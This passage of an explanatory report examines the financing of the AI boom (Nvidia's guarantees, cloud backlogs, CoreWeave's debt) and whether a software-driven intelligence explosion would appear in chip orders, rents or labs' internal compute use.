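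Nvidia could owe up to $118 billion on its guarantees, including smaller ones for other partners, but it had paid nothing by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Subtracting its $390 billion of supply commitments leaves about $150 billion, which probably includes the guarantees and Nvidia's agreements to rent computing from cloud companies. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* put those rental agreements at $29 billion in August.

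Nvidia also held $101 billion of shares in AI startups and neoclouds that buy its chips, according to Tunguz (2026). Even if Nvidia had paid that much in cash and the companies had spent it all on Nvidia's chips in one year, it would account for less than a quarter of the revenue Nvidia expects this fiscal year. The actual fraction is probably much lower, because Nvidia invested over several years and some of the shares have risen in value. Direct investment therefore can't explain most of Nvidia's sales, although Nvidia's guarantees may also have helped customers borrow.

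Nvidia can afford these promises far more easily than Lucent could. It earned $64.9 billion in the quarter to October, so less than two quarters' profit would cover all $118 billion of guarantees. Lucent never earned $8.1 billion in a year. But Nvidia would probably have to pay after demand for AI computing had fallen, when its profits would be lowest.

### How much of the backlog comes from a few labs?

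Cloud companies' backlogs depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Company | Backlog | What a few customers account for |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $625bn, December 2025 | OpenAI, about 45% |
| Oracle | $523bn, November 2025 | OpenAI, about $300bn, or more than half |
| Google Cloud | $240bn, December 2025 | Anthropic now owes at least $121bn |
| CoreWeave | $55.6bn, September 2025 | OpenAI and Meta contracts worth about two thirds as much |

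Most of these backlogs have grown since, so the shares may have changed. Google's share is the least certain, because the $121 billion figure for Anthropic comes from Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and includes contracts signed after the backlog date. Microsoft's backlog had reached $678 billion by June 2026, with at least $215 billion of it from OpenAI.

OpenAI has committed at least $515 billion to Microsoft and Oracle, and Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276 billion. Together these come to about $790 billion, nearly a third of the $2.5 trillion cloud backlog that Nvidia's Colette Kress cited in November. The comparison is rough because the figures have different dates and leave out some of OpenAI's suppliers.

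OpenAI's contracts with cloud companies alone total about ten times its current annualized revenue. It can honor them if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep funding it. If neither happens, several cloud companies will lose orders at the same time, so their backlogs aren't independent forecasts of demand.

### CoreWeave's crisis in October 2026

CoreWeave shows how a company with plenty of orders can still run into trouble with lenders. Its shares fell 25 percent in the week to October 16, despite its reporting a $104 billion backlog at the end of June. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) notes that part of the backlog depends on CoreWeave having the capacity and delivering the service. CoreWeave has to buy the chips first, mostly with borrowed money.

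CoreWeave had around $50 billion of debt. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reports that the yield on bonds it had issued in April rose above 16 percent. The price of a credit default swap, which insures a lender against default, reached about 10 percent of the insured amount per year (1,000 basis points). BNN Bloomberg put the implied chance of default within five years at nearly 63 percent, up from about 30 percent a year earlier.

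That probability depends on how much lenders would lose in a default. A common approximation is:

chance of default = 1 − e^(−yearly premium × years ÷ share of the loan lost)

A premium of 10 percent a year over five years implies a 63 percent chance of default if lenders would lose half the loan, or 57 percent if they would lose 60 percent of it. Sellers of this insurance also charge extra for taking on risk, so the true probability was probably lower than either figure.

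CoreWeave is at risk because it has to replace old loans with more expensive ones. It paid $846 million of net interest in the third quarter, or 23 percent of its revenue. At a 16 percent rate, interest on $50 billion of debt would be $8 billion a year, about 60 percent of the revenue it expects in 2026. CoreWeave won't have to refinance everything at once, and loans secured by chips or customer contracts should cost less. Even so, a lasting rise in borrowing costs could stop it from expanding long before it ran out of customers.

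So far it hasn't. CoreWeave's backlog had risen to about $132.5 billion by the end of September (EconoTimes, 2026, *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*). In November, the company raised the low end of its 2026 capex forecast to $37 billion, from $35 billion, and left the high end at $39 billion. It also ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

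Customers are covering some of the funding gap by paying in advance. They advanced CoreWeave $2.1 billion in the third quarter, more than its entire operating cash flow (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). CoreWeave expects $9 billion of prepayments. Prepayment is better evidence of demand than a signed contract alone, unless the money originally came from a supplier such as Nvidia.

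### Can the largest companies keep paying?

The biggest technology companies have much stronger finances, but they too are starting to spend more than they earn. In August, S&P Global Ratings forecast that free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) would be negative in both 2026 and 2027 for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX as a group. 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026) reports that S&P expected their capex to exceed $1.3 trillion by 2027 and their free cash flow to recover only by 2029. S&P thought 2028 could be the turning point, with revenue growing faster and capex more slowly.

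Since then, the big four have raised their combined spending plans for 2026, and borrowing has kept growing. In November, the Federal Reserve reported that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt now makes up about 31 percent of new investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. According to 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), the Fed found that strong cash flows had limited the hyperscalers' need to borrow, at least until this year.

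Many other obligations don't count as debt. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that seven companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom, have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started and have more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees. The Fed warns against comparing these sums directly with debt, partly because many of the payments are years away and some guarantees may never cost anything.

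Such arrangements let a company with good credit support a weaker one without showing new debt of its own, but they make it hard for lenders to know who would bear the losses if demand fell short. Fed Governor Michael Barr warned that this uncertainty could make a selloff worse. Lenders might then stop funding sound projects along with weak ones, so a fall in construction would be poor evidence of a fall in demand.

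### When spending falls but progress continues

The telecom crash shows that a fall in spending can be misleading. US telecom companies cut their capital spending by about half between 2000 and 2003, but internet traffic kept growing at nearly the same pace. An observer who used network investment to predict the internet's growth would have overestimated it in 1999 and underestimated it in 2002.

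The networks also remained in use after their original owners failed. Global Crossing had spent more than $10 billion on its cables, but after it went bankrupt, a Singaporean company bought a majority stake for $250 million. The new owners of such networks had much less debt to repay, so they could charge less, and cheap capacity later helped make online video affordable.

A similar crash in AI would leave most of the computing power in place for several years. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, about 85 percent of today's capacity is less than two years old. If companies stopped buying chips today and each chip lasted five years, that 85 percent would still be usable in three years. Labs that still had money might be able to rent it cheaply.

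After an investment crash, AI progress would probably slow eventually, because labs would have fewer new chips for training and experiments. A lab that relied on investors might also have to cut its research immediately. Accelerators wear out or become obsolete much faster than fiber, so a glut of them left by a crash wouldn't stay useful for as long.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes "repeated swings" since July 2026 in what investors expect AI companies to earn, while the abilities of frontier AI kept growing. Neither the October nor the November selloff followed a slowdown in AI progress.

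### Does full use make this boom different?

Defenders of the AI boom reply that customers today are waiting for capacity, unlike in the telecom boom, when companies built networks nobody used. NVIDIA announced in November 2025 that "cloud GPUs are sold out", and rental prices for older chips have risen since. There is no glut at present, so the comparison with unused fiber does not fit 2026.

But full data centers are weaker evidence than they seem. An owner with idle GPUs can keep cutting the price until somebody rents them, as long as the rent covers electricity and other running costs, so most GPUs could stay in use even during a glut. Falling rents would reveal a glut sooner than empty racks would, so this year's rise in rents is better evidence for the defenders' view than the claim that everything is in use.

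Suppliers can also buy some of the computing capacity themselves. In 2025, Nvidia, already CoreWeave's supplier and shareholder, promised to buy through April 2032 any capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. If CoreWeave used the guarantee, it could report that it had sold its capacity even though outside demand had fallen short.

Full use of computing capacity today is also weak evidence that customers will need all the capacity companies have ordered for 2028. Suppose customers want 110 units of computing when only 100 exist. If capacity then doubles every year and demand grows by 60 percent a year, customers will want 176 of 200 units after one year and 282 of 400 after two. The initial shortage will be gone and about 30 percent of capacity will be unsold, even though demand kept growing quickly.

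The GPU market has already reversed this quickly. Buyers rushed for scarce H100s in 2023, but rental prices on one-year contracts had fallen by 44 percent by October 2025, even though AI models improved rapidly throughout.

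## Would a software-driven intelligence explosion show up in hardware spending?

Investment can fall while AI keeps improving. AI could also begin to improve much faster while companies kept buying chips at the pace they had already planned. Of the three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion, only the software loop needs no new hardware. Whether a software-driven explosion would show up in chip orders or GPU rental prices depends mainly on whether extra research effort can make up for a shortage of computing power.

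### How software could improve itself on fixed hardware

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use a toy model to explain what might follow if an AI could do all the work of AI research. At first, a lab's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the lab can run AI researchers on half the computing power, so the same chips run two. Ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling of efficiency takes three papers, but two researchers finish those in a month and a half. The doubling after that takes four and a half papers, which four researchers finish in about five weeks. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so in the model the endless series of doublings would finish in eight months.

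If each doubling of efficiency instead took three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings would take the lab two months, then three, then four and a half. Progress would keep slowing even though AI was doing all the research. It speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

Eth and Davidson express this as a number, r, which they call the returns to software research:

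r = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of cumulative research effort

Efficiency here includes gains in ability. An improvement counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. When r is above 1, each doubling of all the research ever done more than doubles efficiency, and progress accelerates on fixed hardware. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes a month, the next four take:

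| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41 days | 55 days | 74 days | 100 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 3 | 19 days | 12 days | 7.6 days | 4.8 days |

With an r of 3, five doublings (a 32-fold gain) would take about 73 days. A lab could begin just after one quarterly earnings report and finish all five doublings before the next. Eventually r would have to fall, because there must be some limit to what a given set of chips can do.

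### Is r above 1?

Nobody can measure r for AI researchers that don't exist yet, so economists estimate it from human research. They divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same years. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that the efficiency of AI models doubles about 1.33 times a year, while the research staff of leading labs doubles about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07.

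Epoch AI has made similar estimates for older fields. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, cover language models, and Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from computer vision:

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
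| Epoch AI | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |

Most of these central values are above 1, but nearly all the ranges extend below it. Eth and Davidson guess that the true value is between 1 and 4, because the historical studies miss some gains in ability and some improvements that labs make after a model's main training. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a lab with fixed hardware, because human researchers had a growing supply of chips to experiment on. They put the chance of an explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming hardware stays fixed and nobody deliberately slows the process down.

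Tadepalli argues that r alone isn't enough. In his model, research consists of many tasks that depend on one another. If AI only gets more efficient at tasks it can already do, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. If it only learns new tasks, the lab has to spread the same chips over more work. An explosion needs AI to improve quickly in both ways. He estimates that AI is learning new tasks more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

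Both conditions held in 49 percent of his 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than everything else combined. His model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

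*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a different method and concludes that the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet. It calculates that for the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported in early 2026 that Claude had made them about four times as productive, after its models had gained about 16 points. That averages 9 percent per point, and the engineers probably overestimated their gains. But the effect of each point seems to be growing, so the 9 percent figure may soon be out of date.

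Even if an explosion begins, it may be smaller than the table of doubling times suggests. Davidson and Houlden simulated explosions with different values of r, different initial speed-ups from automating research and different distances to the physical limits of software. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20 percent. These are years of progress at recent rates, which came from better chips and bigger budgets as well as better software.

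An explosion would also be hard to recognize at first if r were only slightly above 1. At Tadepalli's value of 1.07, each doubling would take only about 4 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling took a month, the lab would complete about 17 doublings in a year, compared with 12 at a constant pace, but the two paths would be almost identical for the first few months.

### Would experiments hold it back?

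A million AI researchers could have a million ideas by lunchtime, but they would still have to test them, and tests run on chips. Epoch AI has argued that if AI research needs ideas and experiments in fairly fixed proportions, software could accelerate only until the lab ran short of computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out this objection using a formula that economists apply to many industries, the constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

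research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, adding more of one input eventually becomes almost no use without more of the other. If it is above 1, a lab can make up for scarce compute with more cognitive labor. If it equals 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of compute and labor.

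Suppose a lab starts with one unit of each input, so that its output is 1, and AI then gives it 1,000 times as much research labor. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the output is:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1,000) = 2.0

If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and the output is:

(0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² = 266

The same army of AI researchers therefore either doubles the pace of research or multiplies it by 266. The table adds two values in between and shows what the lab would gain by then doubling its compute for experiments:

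| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 1,000 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor | Gain from then doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 73% |
| 1 | 32 | No limit | 41% |
| 2 | 266 | No limit | 3% |

Forethought discusses the 0.83 case, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. At that rate, a year's progress would still take less than two weeks.

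### Evidence from the labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper over that period while researchers' pay rose. If labs responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests they can easily substitute compute for researchers.

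They did respond that way, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. At that value, 1,000 times the labor would raise output about 330-fold.

But the models were growing too. In 2016, a researcher could test an idea on something close to the best model of the day for a modest sum. By 2024, the same kind of test cost far more. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the best models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though the price of a calculation fell. The estimated elasticity in this version was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

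The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab and year, and the staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every lab's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the −0.10 estimate could be badly wrong.

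One reply from supporters of the explosion argument is that better software reduces the computing power needed for experiments as well as for AI researchers. If a lab can train a given model with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that kind, so labor and experiments grow together and the elasticity matters much less. This works only if small experiments remain useful. If every worthwhile test has to be close to the size of the newest model, and the newest model keeps growing, the lab can run no more tests than before.

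Some evidence suggests that small experiments can be enough. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Eth and Davidson add that AI researchers with plenty of time could catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and analyze each result more thoroughly. They could also focus on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools.

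AI's judgment about research seems to be improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by Claude with those made by human researchers. In April 2026, the company's Mythos Preview model beat the humans 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. The comparison doesn't show how much computing power better decisions would save.

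Ho and Whitfill consider the data behind the whole debate less reliable than most people realize, and they call for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a lab could give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, then compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the people, twice the compute or both. If twice the compute alone would nearly double their progress and twice the people alone would barely help, the elasticity is probably low.

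### What outsiders would see

The last column of the elasticity table shows why hardware markets might react so differently. At an elasticity of 0.5, a lab with abundant AI researchers could double its research output by doubling its compute for experiments, so it would have a strong reason to outbid other customers for GPUs. At an elasticity of 2, doubling that compute would add only 3 percent to its output, and the lab would have little reason to rush to buy more.

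| | Compute is the bottleneck | AI labor replaces compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPU rents | Jump within weeks, especially for large clusters | Little change at first |
| Chip orders and prepayments | Jump within a quarter or so | Continue as planned |
| Capex | Rises, at first mainly through higher prices | Continues as planned |
| Chip deliveries | No faster for about nine months | No faster |
| Performance on the same chips | Improves somewhat faster | Improves much faster |

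Chipmakers could not respond quickly in either case. An accelerator takes about nine months to go from order to operation, a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and a chip factory takes two to three years. If r were 3 and the first doubling took a month, most of the explosion would be over before a chip ordered on the first day arrived. Until then, a lab that urgently needed more computing power could only get it from other users, so its demand would raise prices without adding machines.

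A slower explosion would leave more time for hardware spending to reflect it. Labs currently need months to train each new model. Suppose an explosion needed a long series of training runs and the first took two months. If each run took 25 percent less time than the last, the whole series would take eight months. If each took 10 percent less, it would take 20 months, long enough for new chips to arrive and appear in several quarterly reports.

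Hardware indicators would react most strongly in the case where a software-driven explosion is least likely to get far. If compute is a tight bottleneck, hardware orders and compute rental prices jump, but research output soon hits a ceiling. If labor can replace compute, the explosion can keep going, and hardware purchases may barely change for months.

This contrast is partly too simple, because AI researchers themselves run on chips. Even at an elasticity of 2, doubling the number of AI researchers from 1,000 to 2,000 would nearly double research output, so a lab would want more chips in either case. But it could also run more researchers on its existing machines by improving its software, or move machines away from serving customers. OpenAI used about half its computing power to serve customers in 2025, so it could have roughly doubled its research compute without buying any GPUs by giving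 up nearly all its revenue. More realistically, a lab might move a tenth or a fifth.

A jump in rents and orders would also be easy to misread. Rents rose sharply in 2026 because of growing use, late deliveries and expensive components. An intelligence explosion limited by scarce compute could produce much the same pattern.

### The DeepSeek test

Better software could in principle reduce chip purchases, since each task would need fewer chips. Investors worried about this in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on January 20. R1 was a reasoning model that anyone could download, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model, V3, at about $5.6 million. This left out earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips, but was still far less than many people thought such a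 model required.

On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost nearly $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss in US stock market history.

Purchases kept growing. The eight cloud companies that TrendForce followed spent 61 percent more in 2025 than in 2024. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $39.3 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 to $57 billion in the quarter ending in October. Its shares had more than recovered by the summer of 2025.

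This is weaker evidence that the Jevons paradox applies to AI chips than some observers thought when they took it as proof. Companies had decided on much of their 2025 spending before DeepSeek's release, and Meta announced a budget of $60 billion to $65 billion three days before Nvidia's shares fell. The efficiency gain was also less surprising than news reports made it seem. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that month that V3 was roughly in line with the steady fall in AI costs. If he was right, buyers had already allowed for improvements of that size, and their spending afterward shows little about how they would react to a much larger one.

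DeepSeek's release shows that an efficiency gain can frighten investors without reducing chip orders. Anyone who had treated Nvidia's share price as a forecast of chip demand would have been wrong within months.

The rebound in demand would be much harder to sustain in a real software explosion. If the same chips could do 32 times as much work after 73 days, customers would have to find 32 times as much work in that time to keep them busy. Few businesses could reorganize that quickly. Customers might therefore need fewer chips for a while, and rents could fall unless the labs used the spare machines for research. A lab in the middle of an explosion would have good reason to do that, so the total number of chips in use might hardly change.

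### Signs inside the labs

Since a software-driven intelligence explosion might not raise hardware spending, better evidence would come from how labs use the machines they already have. OpenAI has published the most about this. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows that by mid-August the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Tunguz puts the figure for late March at $14. The organization's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its people worked, whereas before June they had worked less than the people did.

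In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) raised the figure for median spending to $2,400 a day. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing model-serving code.

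The median researcher's use of AI therefore grew about 170-fold between March and October, while the success rate doubled. These figures suggest that use, which is an input to research, can grow far faster than results. The success rates are hard to compare over time, since researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve. Agents also still needed supervision on longer tasks. A person stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the six months before September.

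Even this much internal use would barely show up in a lab's spending. If 2,000 researchers each used an average of $5,000 of AI a day, 250 days a year, the total would be $2.5 billion a year at list prices. OpenAI's adjusted operating costs were about $21 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $84 billion, so this use would account for about 3 percent of them. That use could grow tenfold before anyone reading the lab's accounts could be sure that something unusual was happening.

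When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This share is more useful than dollars per researcher because it shows which work is gaining compute at the expense of other work. But a share that grew 100-fold must have started below 1 percent, and without the current figure, outsiders can't tell whether agents now use 2 percent or 60 percent of research compute.

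OpenAI's September report also describes a change in research that a count of the company's GPUs would not have revealed. On August 7, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure computers because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the GPUs assigned to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Researchers moved other work onto the free machines, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop, so the total hardly changed. A lab could just as easily shift GPUs toward self-improvement with little change in the total.

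Customers might notice such a shift before investors did. If a lab moved many machines to research, it might tighten usage limits, raise prices or stop accepting new customers for its best model. It might also keep that model to itself, since a model that speeds up research could be worth more inside the lab than on the market. Each of these steps also has ordinary explanations, such as a shortage of chips or, as with Astra, worries about security. Rationing would be stronger evidence of a shift if it got worse while the lab was receiving plenty of new chips.

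Outsiders can directly measure the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Tadepalli cites an estimate, based on the prices of open-weight models, that the compute needed to reach a given score on a graduate-level science test has been falling about 3.2-fold a year. A steady fall at that rate is ordinary progress. In a software-driven explosion, the fall should keep accelerating without a matching rise in chip deliveries. But prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits, and if a lab kept its best methods secret, public prices would not change until a rival caught up.

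Tests of released models give another partial view. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Such tests can't cover models that a lab uses only internally, and those are the models that would drive an explosion.

An acceleration could also stay narrow for some time, with AI getting much better at work that a computer can check quickly, such as making training code run faster, but not at most of what customers pay for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. In that case, revenue from AI products wouldn't reveal the change any sooner than chip orders would. The gains might also run out, so a few months of rapid progress wouldn't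 prove that a lasting explosion had begun. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't be made more than twice as fast.

According to the same paper, three kinds of figures would help most: how fast algorithms are improving inside each lab, how the lab divides its research budget between staff, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of its technical advances come from AI. OpenAI's reports cover some of these but leave out the budget shares. They also show why the compute question is still open. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI couldn't attribute the rise to its agents alone because so much new computing power had also arrived. The company says compute is already limiting its progress and may matter more as other obstacles disappear, as we would expect if the elasticity were below 1.

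OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improvement. On the same weekend as the September report, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). For now, each lab decides what to publish and when, and a lab that believed it was ahead of its rivals would have a strong reason to stop publishing.
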